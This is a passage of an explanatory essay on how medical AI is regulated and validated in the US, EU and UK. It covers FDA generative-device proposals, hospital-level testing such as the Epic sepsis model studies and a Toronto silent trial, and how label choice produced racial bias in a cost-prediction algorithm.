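These choices could decide whether a device passes. Suppose five radiologists find 70%, 78%, 82%, 88% and 94% of cancers. A program that finds 83% beats the median. It would help the first three radiologists' patients if it replaced those radiologists, but it would harm the patients of the other two if it replaced them. Measured against a panel's consensus, the same program would miss 17 cancers in 100, and the regulator would still have to decide whether that was acceptable. Averages can also hide which mistakes a program makes. A program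 could match the median doctor overall but send home patients with asthma whom no doctor would send home.

#### More doubt before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA is asking whether it should sometimes accept greater uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, or watch for declining performance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency has not decided how to divide this work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others.

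Monitoring a program after sale would have to be done on a large scale to replace evidence gathered before sale. If clinicians review 200 outputs a month from a program that makes serious errors in 1% of cases, they should find about two errors a month. If the error rate doubles, they should find about four, but they would find four or more in about one month in seven even if the rate had not changed. It could take many months to be sure that the program had got worse, and during that time it would be harming twice as many patients as before.

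The FDA is already trying a version of the exchange. Companies in its TEMPO pilot can sell their products without prior authorisation while they collect data from ordinary use, MedTech Dive reports. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. But Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance also allowed companies to settle remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after sale, and that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

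#### Models that belong to somebody else

Many generative devices will rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained. The device maker may know little about the model's training data and may not hear about every update. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, which device makers could then cite in their applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive, compared this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA its recipe without telling the drug company.

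The device maker would still have to test the finished product, and rightly so, since only the device maker knows what it is selling the product for. A voluntary file would also be of limited use if the developers with the most to hide didn't submit one. The FDA has asked how contracts and technical controls could alert device makers when a model changes. Device makers need to detect these changes to follow an approved change plan.

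### What the comments asked for

While provider groups wanted developers to be responsible for the tools, business groups mostly wanted clearer rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on each axis, because two manufacturers might otherwise describe similar products differently. It warned that if the grid had sharp boundaries, companies would be tempted to design products to fit the boundaries rather than to address the risk. It also wanted the FDA to count the harm of sending people to a doctor unnecessarily, as well as the harm of failing to send people who need one.

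The Chamber disliked the term "competency" because a general label might suggest that a program has a doctor's all-round ability. It preferred tests of particular tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to call for help. This is a good criticism, and it would make the rules stricter in one respect, since a program that had passed a test on pneumonia could not use the result to support claims about meningitis.

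Some argue for stricter controls on devices that patients use without a clinician, because people without medical training are less likely to spot an error (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The Chamber replied that a device should not count as riskier merely because a patient uses it, since information to discuss at the next appointment is very different from advice to change a dose today. Both points can be right, and the FDA could assume that patients will miss errors and then consider how soon they might act on one.

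Groups disagreed about monitoring before the paper appeared. In 2025 the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use, and it received more than 100 replies, according to Healthcare Dive. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. The 510(k) process limits how many uses a company can apply for at once, which the hospital association thought slowed adoption and raised costs. The association suggested a simpler process for manufacturers that submitted detailed monitoring plans.

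Radiologists and manufacturers also disagreed about whether the FDA should change how it regulates generative AI. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its routes to market.

Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA could carry out its ideas under existing law. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within current processes, but those for monitoring may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law. If so, trading early certainty for later monitoring is risky, because the FDA could immediately relax its requirements for testing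 before sale but wait years for the power to enforce monitoring.

### The European Union

European law leaves most of the checking to notified bodies, organisations that national governments appoint to assess devices and that manufacturers pay. The manufacturer shows one of them that its device meets the requirements of the Medical Device Regulation, including a clinical evaluation, and then puts a CE mark on the device. Critics worry that notified bodies get their income from the companies they examine. Governments reduce but do not remove this danger by supervising the notified bodies, whose appointments they can withdraw.

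In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, the lower of the two middle classes, so a notified body must assess it. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. A program that advised doctors which pneumonia patients to send home would probably be Class III, the highest, because a mistake could kill a patient. In the United States, a moderate-risk program can often reach the market because it resembles an older one.

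When AI needs a notified body's assessment, the AI Act adds duties beyond those in medical device law. Two of these added duties directly affect which correlations a model may use.

The first concerns data. Training and test data must be relevant to the intended purpose and sufficiently representative of the people hospitals will use the system on. Developers must look for biases and gaps, and record their assumptions about what the data measure. The pneumonia researchers would have had to record their assumption that patients with a low risk of dying in hospital would also have a low risk at home. An assessor who read that could have asked about patients with asthma, although the Act does not guarantee that anyone would think to ask.

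The second concerns human oversight. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard its output or stop it. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These duties are meant to make oversight possible, but they do not guarantee that a tired doctor will notice an error.

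None of this applies to medical devices yet. The duties for AI in regulated products were due in August 2027, but the EU has postponed them to August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the final vote in June 2026 (423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions) and explains the delay as a way to avoid legal uncertainty. Devices already on sale when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless the maker significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore be using two similar programs in 2029, only one of which has met the rules on data.

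Device law is also under revision. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would put some software in lower risk classes and end the five-year limit on certificates. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission would be left to add comparable requirements to device law later. The Parliament and the member states have to agree on a text before the changes take effect. Manufacturers say they need relief from overlapping rules, and the June amendments already gave machinery makers such relief. For medical AI, the change would be harmless if device law gained equivalent duties on data and oversight at the same time, but a delay of years would be a real loss.

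### The United Kingdom

British rules still derive largely from older European law. Makers of some diagnostic software can declare for themselves that it meets the requirements, although a notified body would have to assess the same software in the EU. Great Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark.

The government set up its National Commission to advise on replacement rules for AI in healthcare. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) gives it a remit beyond device safety that includes accountability, clinical practice and how health organisations govern the tools they use. The Commission published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026, and the government accepted them in October. Accepting them does not change the law, so manufacturers remain under the existing rules until the government replaces those rules.

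Staged authorisation is the recommendation most relevant to the debate over testing before or after sale. A regulator first permits limited use of a device, then widens the permission as evidence arrives. At the first stage, a few hospitals might use the pneumonia program while a doctor still saw every patient before discharge. The maker would have to show that patients the program rated "low risk" did well at home before more hospitals could use it or doctors could rely on it more heavily.

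Compared with a single decision before sale or a promise to monitor later, the scheme exposes fewer patients while the evidence is weak and gives the maker a commercial reason to collect more. It would fail if the regulator let devices through each stage because it lacked the staff to examine them, or if hospitals that had already paid for a program resisted losing it. The regulator would also need to decide in advance which results would stop a device from moving to the next stage.

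### Who has to prove what, and when

In all three systems the maker carries the burden of proof before sale, at least formally. They differ more in what happens later.

| | Before sale | After sale |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker usually shows equivalence to an older device; new or high-risk devices need evidence of their own | A 510(k) clearance has no expiry date, and to order a recall the FDA must find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
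| European Union | The maker satisfies a notified body, or declares compliance itself in the lowest class | The maker keeps its clinical evaluation up to date and must renew its certificate within five years |
| United Kingdom, under staged authorisation | The maker shows enough to justify limited use | The maker must produce further evidence to win wider use |

Most American recalls are voluntary, and the FDA has other ways to put pressure on a company. But if a company resists once a device is on sale, the burden of proof shifts largely to the agency. Accepting more uncertainty before sale would therefore postpone some tests and also change what happens if the evidence remains unclear. The device would stay on the market, whereas under the old approach it would have been kept off.

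In Europe the burden of proof returns to the maker whenever a device's certificate comes up for renewal, which is a good reason to be cautious about ending the five-year limit on certificates. Staged authorisation would return it sooner. The FDA could do something similar by granting generative devices permission that lapses unless the maker supplies the promised results, though it might need new powers from Congress.

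### Too slow or too lenient

Critics accuse regulators both of keeping good tools from patients and of letting through tools that nobody has tested properly, sometimes citing the same device for both complaints.

The complaint that regulators are slow has some merit. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance came years later. Covington warns that formal policy on generative devices could also take months or years. Rick Abramson, who heads the FDA's digital health centre, has said formal guidance is the goal. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that many companies keep to administrative tools and other products outside the device rules because nobody wants to go first. As a result, patients may get unregulated software when a regulated version would have been safer.

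Defenders reply that this problem comes more from unclear rules than from strict ones. Sharif Vakili, whose company UpDoc uses AI agents to follow up patients between visits, told MedTech Dive that regulatory leadership mattered most, since without it companies would face a patchwork of rules or a backlash against bad products. The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, so it has not blocked older kinds of AI, and change plans remove some of the delay for updates. A few months' wait does patients little harm if a tool offers only a small improvement, but much more if it finds a treatable disease that doctors usually miss. A sensible regulator would therefore move faster for such a tool, as the breakthrough scheme tries to do.

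Defenders can answer the charge of weak evidence by saying that many authorised programs do modest jobs, such as measuring the heart or outlining an organ before radiotherapy. Stored images are a fair test of whether a program measures correctly, and a randomised trial of every measuring tool would waste money and patients' time. This reply is convincing for measurements, but it does not cover programs that change who gets treatment, because stored records cannot show what would have happened to patients under different care. The small number of randomised studies of such programs is a serious gap, and a regulator does not fill it by accepting evidence that a new program is equivalent to an older one.

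More testing before sale would narrow that gap but cause further delay. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much harm an undetected error could do and how easily it could be reversed. A device used to decide whether to send patients home needs the extra testing before sale, while evidence on a device that draws outlines for a specialist to correct before treatment can come from ordinary use.

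Someone also has to collect evidence from ordinary use. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors ought to make sure their products keep working but do not always do so. She said that academic medical centres such as her own university's do a lot of their own checking to make sure AI tools are safe and effective.

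## The view that each hospital must test a tool on its own patients

Academic hospitals such as Owens's choose to do this checking. The fifth view is that every hospital should have to do it, because a correlation that held where the maker tested a tool may not hold on the ward where doctors will act on it. A regulator can keep bad products off the market but cannot tell a hospital how well a good one will work there.

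### Why approval may not be enough

Suppose a sepsis program bases its predictions partly on whether a doctor has ordered a lactate test, a blood test that helps show how badly an infection is affecting the body. At one hospital, doctors order the test only when they are worried. Of 1,000 patients there, 50 have sepsis, and the doctors test 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. A tested patient therefore has about a 30% chance of sepsis. A second hospital with the same sepsis rate tests everyone on admission, so a tested patient there has only a 5% chance. The patients and laboratory equipment could be identical at both hospitals, but the correlation disappears because of a local testing rule that a regulator would have little reason to ask about.

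If a regulator required tests in 20 hospitals, the results would show how much the program's accuracy varies, but not how accurate it would be in another hospital. Any of the 20 could also change its rule on blood tests a year later. Alexey Youssef and colleagues (2023) therefore argued in Nature Medicine that hospitals should test models repeatedly on their own patients instead of relying on a single external validation, a test on patients from places or times that the developers did not use.

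Studies of AI for medical images often include no external validation. Kelly and colleagues cite a review of 516 such studies, of which only 6% included it. The share has probably risen since. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, confirmed independent external validation in 173 of 705 studies, about a quarter.

Local testing is compatible with London's demand for proven performance, and he co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), which argues for local evaluation. The need for local testing varies between tools. Kelly and colleagues suggest that large, varied collections of images from many centres may solve much of the problem for image classification, but they expect models that use hospital records to need some training at each site.

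### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, whose software many American hospitals use to keep patient records. Hundreds of hospitals used the first version, which came as a feature of that software and had no FDA authorisation. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours.

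According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated its model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic used billing codes to label cases of sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who led the later evaluation, objected in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss sepsis. In his view, Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

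#### What the Michigan researchers found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. It defined sepsis by clinical criteria as well as diagnosis codes, and ignored scores from after sepsis had begun. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

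The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, it raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of the alarms were correct, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alarm. An alarm is most likely to help patients with sepsis whose doctors have not given them antibiotics promptly. The model flagged 183 such cases, one for every 38 stays with an alarm.

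Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before live use. It said a higher threshold would have suited ward doctors and nurses better. Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed.

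The point about the 183 patients is fair, but the choice of threshold does not explain the model's poor AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and when it starts.

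A second Michigan study, in 2024, found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the study covered 77,000 adults, and the AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that the AUC fell to 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected doctors' suspicion of sepsis.

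#### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the new model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Hospitals can also train it on their own past records.

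*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 visits to four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
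|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new model outperformed the old one everywhere. The old model's AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, possibly far fewer. The new model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the study left out 30% of Michigan's cases but only 10% of Emory's. A hospital with a slow laboratory would therefore benefit less from the same software.

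The second version also performed better in other evaluations. Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found an AUC of 0.90 in an emergency department, against 0.77 for the original. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it silently in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and found an AUC of 0.89. The AUC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order.

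The label still depends partly on doctors. When researchers compute Sepsis-3 from records, they count an infection as suspected only if somebody took a culture and gave antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed cannot be counted as a missed case. An alarm could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues (2026) found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live, so this effect is less likely to have distorted their results.

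By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review that pooled outside tests of Epic's models and found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned first-generation models, and that it also advises customers to validate models locally, as the review recommends.

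The 2021 study supports local testing less strongly than people often assume. Its most important finding was about the label and the timing of predictions, and a regulator could have discovered that at almost any hospital by counting only early predictions. A hospital that repeated Epic's method on its own records might have found little wrong. The four-site comparison is better evidence, because even with a sound method and a better model, no hospital could have predicted its results from the others'.

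### The steps before and after live use

A careful hospital tests a tool in stages and stops if the tool fails one. Hospitals differ on who approves each stage, but the arrangement below would give each decision to people who can judge it.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Who signs it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the intended use | Whether the tool suits the hospital's patients, staff and purpose | Whether it works | The head of the clinical service |
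| Test on local past records | Accuracy and calibration, overall and in large groups of patients | Faults in the live data | Data scientists and a clinician who knows the records |
| Silent trial | Missing, late or altered inputs, and accuracy on current patients | How staff will respond | The hospital's AI committee, with an ethics board if it is research |
| Set the threshold | How many alarms and missed cases each setting produces | Which balance is right | The doctors and nurses who will answer the alarms |
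| Start under supervision | Whether staff understand the tool and have time for it | Rare harms | The medical director or safety officer |
| Monitor | Changes in inputs, alarms and accuracy | Whether an alarm prevented an illness or was false | The AI committee |
| Switch off | Whether the tool has crossed an agreed limit | Faults for which nobody set a limit | A named executive, though any senior clinician should be able to suspend it |

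The first step can make the others unnecessary. In the Massachusetts trial, the AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that wanted the tool mainly for intensive care could reasonably decide from the 0.76 figure not to go on to the other steps.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that each hospital build a test set from a representative sample of its own patients and keep it from developers, so that the hospital can compare rival products fairly. Duke University's hospitals also measure the work a model creates. *Accelerating health system innovation* lists the number of alerts per shift, the time needed to assess each one, and the consequences of each kind of error.

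A model can look more accurate on past records than it would be in use, because those records include information that arrived after the prediction would have been made. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, gives the example of researchers who exclude patients for a reason that nobody could have known at the time of the prediction. A silent trial exposes this mistake because the model has only the information that has arrived so far.

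#### A silent trial in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for babies with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Most cases get better without treatment but some need surgery, and doctors may use painful tests involving radiation to tell which. The model estimated the need for surgery from ultrasound images. Its developers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children trained it on images from 294 patients, and it had an AUC of 0.90 on a held-back fifth of the images.

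From August to December 2020, the team ran the model silently on new patients at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery. The researchers first noticed that the new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61, and that the balance of left and right kidneys had changed. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51.

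The team then found that the training images were JPEGs, a format that discards some detail to save space, but the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. When they converted the new images to JPEG, the AUC rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients, in which the AUC was 0.91 and sensitivity was 97%. Specificity was 54%, so the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

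This trial supports the fifth view well because the fault arose in the hospital that built the model. The trial could not show whether babies would have fewer painful tests, because nobody acted on the predictions.

Many silent trials check less than this one did. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Nearly all the trials reported measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the tools' outputs against what clinicians had established about the patients. Melissa McCradden, who leads Project CANAIRI, which is writing guidance, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

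#### Choosing a threshold and going live

The Massachusetts trial also shows how the choice of threshold affects staff workload. At a threshold of 9, which balanced sensitivity against specificity, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 21% of all visits, or about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals. Only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. If each assessment took ten minutes, the hospitals would need more than 40 hours of staff time every day. Raising the threshold would reduce the work, but fewer than half of the alarms were correct even at very high scores, which few patients reached.

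The definition of sepsis also affected the results. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare, the federal insurance programme, uses to judge hospitals, and 0.85 under one that public health officials use to count cases. A hospital therefore has to decide what counts as sepsis before it can measure how well the alarm works.

A supervised pilot on one or two wards shows whether people can use the tool, but the absence of serious harm in a pilot is weak evidence that the tool is safe. If the tool seriously harms one patient in 1,000, a pilot with 500 patients has about a 60% chance of recording no serious harm.

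#### Monitoring and stopping

Conditions can change within weeks. Michigan Medicine reports that alerts from the first Epic model jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned operations. Hospitals can detect a change like that by counting daily alerts. Measuring accuracy is harder once staff act on the alerts. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records may show a false alarm.

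The hospital should therefore agree in advance on which events will make it stop using the tool, such as a broken data feed, an unannounced change by the supplier, or two months in which the share of alarms that are correct falls below a set level. It also needs a plan for working without the tool. Wong and colleagues (2026) wanted to test both versions silently but could not, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models.

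### Safety cases and audits

In England, the National Health Service has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management, keep a hazard log, and write a safety case.

A hazard log lists what could go wrong, why, how it could hurt a patient and what will prevent it. An entry for the pneumonia model might name the hazard as a low risk score for a patient with asthma, and the cause as the intensive care that such patients received in the training records. Staff would rate the severity and likelihood of harm, add a control, such as hiding the score for these patients, and rate the risk again. The safety case then sets out the argument and evidence that the remaining risks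 are acceptable. This process makes a named clinician responsible for the decision, and DCB0160 requires the hospital to consider its own wards instead of relying on the manufacturer's document. However, a log can contain only the hazards that somebody thought of. Both standards were written for health software in general, and neither sets a minimum accuracy or requires a silent trial.

The medical algorithmic audit, which Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published in 2022, is a way to find hazards that nobody has thought of. The auditors map how a tool fits into care and list the ways it could fail. They then look for those failures by examining individual errors, testing particular groups of patients and giving the tool difficult cases. In a related study, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022) audited a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. Its AUC was 0.994 at first and 0.980 on patients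 from elsewhere. Despite these high scores, the audit found that the original threshold gave a different balance of errors on the new patients, and that the model made more mistakes when a patient's bones were already abnormal, as in Paget's disease. Most hospitals could do a small version of this audit by having a specialist review every error from the silent trial.

American hospitals have only voluntary guidance. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, published it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. It covers seven areas:

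- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- monitoring of quality
- confidential reporting of safety incidents
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

The two organisations said that playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow. Certification could give hospitals a reason to do the work, but it would mostly assess their processes, and a hospital with a sound process can still buy a poor tool.

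### Whether hospitals can do the work

American hospitals say they are checking predictive AI more. ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal report, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Healthcare Dive gives the report's figures on checking among those hospitals. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes an earlier study of 2023 data by Paige Nong and colleagues.

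| Hospitals using predictive AI that reported | 2023 data | 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| Checking accuracy | 61% | 82% |
| Checking for bias | 44% | 74% |
| Evaluating or monitoring after launch | – | 79% |

The two analyses may have counted differently, so the rise could be smaller than it looks. Hospitals also reported their own practices, and a hospital could count as checking accuracy without having tested every model or run a silent trial.

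Nong's study found that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models. In the federal survey, larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to report local checks, according to *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance*. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A small rural hospital may not be able to afford a data scientist.

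Small hospitals also have too few patients, a problem that money would not solve. The two smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts trial saw 102 cases of Sepsis-3 between them in five and a half months, or about 50 each. If a model caught 40 of 50 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. A check for bias would be close to meaningless, because a group that made up a tenth of the patients would supply about five cases. Requiring every hospital to prove a tool's accuracy using only its own patients would therefore either exclude small hospitals or leave them with tests of little use.

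In 2024 Nigam Shah, John Halamka and colleagues proposed in JAMA that the United States set up a national network of assurance laboratories to test health AI for developers and hospitals. Shah was also among the researchers who called for repeated local validation. The two ideas can work together if the laboratories run the tests that small hospitals cannot.

Critics objected to who would run the testing laboratories. The Coalition for Health AI planned to certify them, and its members included large technology companies and hospital systems that develop AI themselves. Republican members of Congress worried about conflicts of interest, and some smaller companies feared that established competitors would in effect decide whether they could sell their products. Independent funding and a ban on testing competitors' products would reduce that danger. A more basic objection follows from the fifth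 view, because a laboratory tests a tool on its own data rather than on the hospital's. A laboratory might have found the timing problem in Epic's first model, but it could not have told Michigan to set the second model at 14 instead of 37.

The four-site study applied one agreed method separately at each health system and combined only the results, so no patient data left the site. This suggests a better division of labour, in which a laboratory could write the test, help small hospitals run it and show them how their results compare with those of similar hospitals. This arrangement would fit the UK Commission's emphasis on shared responsibility, which HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) welcomed. Each hospital would still have to run the tool silently on its own live data, since no outside laboratory would have seen the change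 of file format in Toronto.

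## The view that patients and the public should help choose the target

A hospital that tests a tool on its own patients learns how well the tool predicts its label and how many alarms it raises. The test does not show whether the label is the right thing to predict, or which balance of missed cases and false alarms is right. Some people therefore think patients and the public should help decide what a model predicts and when it raises an alarm.

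### Why expertise may not be enough

Medical and statistical training qualifies people to judge facts. A data scientist can calculate that a lower threshold will find 20 more cancers and send 900 more healthy people for biopsies, and a surgeon can say how often a biopsy causes an infection. But deciding whether 20 cancers are worth 900 biopsies requires judging how bad each outcome is for the people who go through it, and neither expert has special knowledge of that. A pneumonia patient who badly wanted to go home might reasonably have accepted a 2% risk of death instead of the clinicians' limit of about 1%, and a more anxious patient might have refused anything above 0.5%.

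A developer who wants to find the sickest patients could label patients by how many diseases they have, how much pain they are in, the size of their hospital bills or the years of life they stand to lose. Each label puts different people at the top of the list, so choosing one means deciding what the care is for.

Doctors have always made such judgements for patients, and many patients are glad to let them. But a doctor can ask the patient first, whereas a developer sets a label once for thousands of people without consulting them.

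The argument does not cover factual questions about labels, such as whether billing codes record sepsis reliably, because a vote would not settle them.

### Cost in place of need

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the product's inputs, the label it was trained to predict, its scores, and data on the patients' later health. Outside researchers rarely get such data.

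The sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The model used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The model forecast costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers pointed to other barriers, such as poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Because less money was spent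 on equally ill Black patients, an accurate cost forecast was bound to understate their need.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group that the hospital automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would not achieve that, because it has to predict illness in advance, so the researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second model was a little worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model.

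Doctors' decisions made little difference to the share of Black patients among those who joined the programme. It was 19.2%, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

Predicting cost makes some sense for a programme that partly aims to save money. An insurer and a patient could look at the same figures and prefer different labels. Neither cost nor the number of illnesses measures who would benefit most from the extra help. Counting illnesses can also miss those of people who seldom see a doctor, because they have fewer diagnoses on record.

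The manufacturer, Optum, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Working with the researchers, it found that a label combining health and cost reduced one measure of the bias by 84%. The researchers also offered other organisations free help with removing bias, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that New York's financial and health regulators had begun an investigation and called the results unlawful, whether intentional or not. The regulators told Optum to stop using the model or produce evidence against the study, according to the AI Incident Database. These sources do not show how many hospitals changed the way they chose patients.

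### Pain in place of a radiologist's grade

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or radiologists may miss something inside it when they grade the X-rays. Radiologists commonly use the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations.

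Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second explanation by changing the label. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray observations to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee, then tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on a 100-point pain scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points. Adjusting for the network's predictions instead reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

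The network's only input was the X-ray, so it could not have learned directly about a patient's stress or income. It might have learned to recognise race from the image, as other models can, and predicted more pain for that reason. The researchers checked for this and found that the network still predicted pain among patients of the same race. When the training data included Black patients, the network explained about five times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grades did, compared with 2.3 times as much when the researchers left those patients out.

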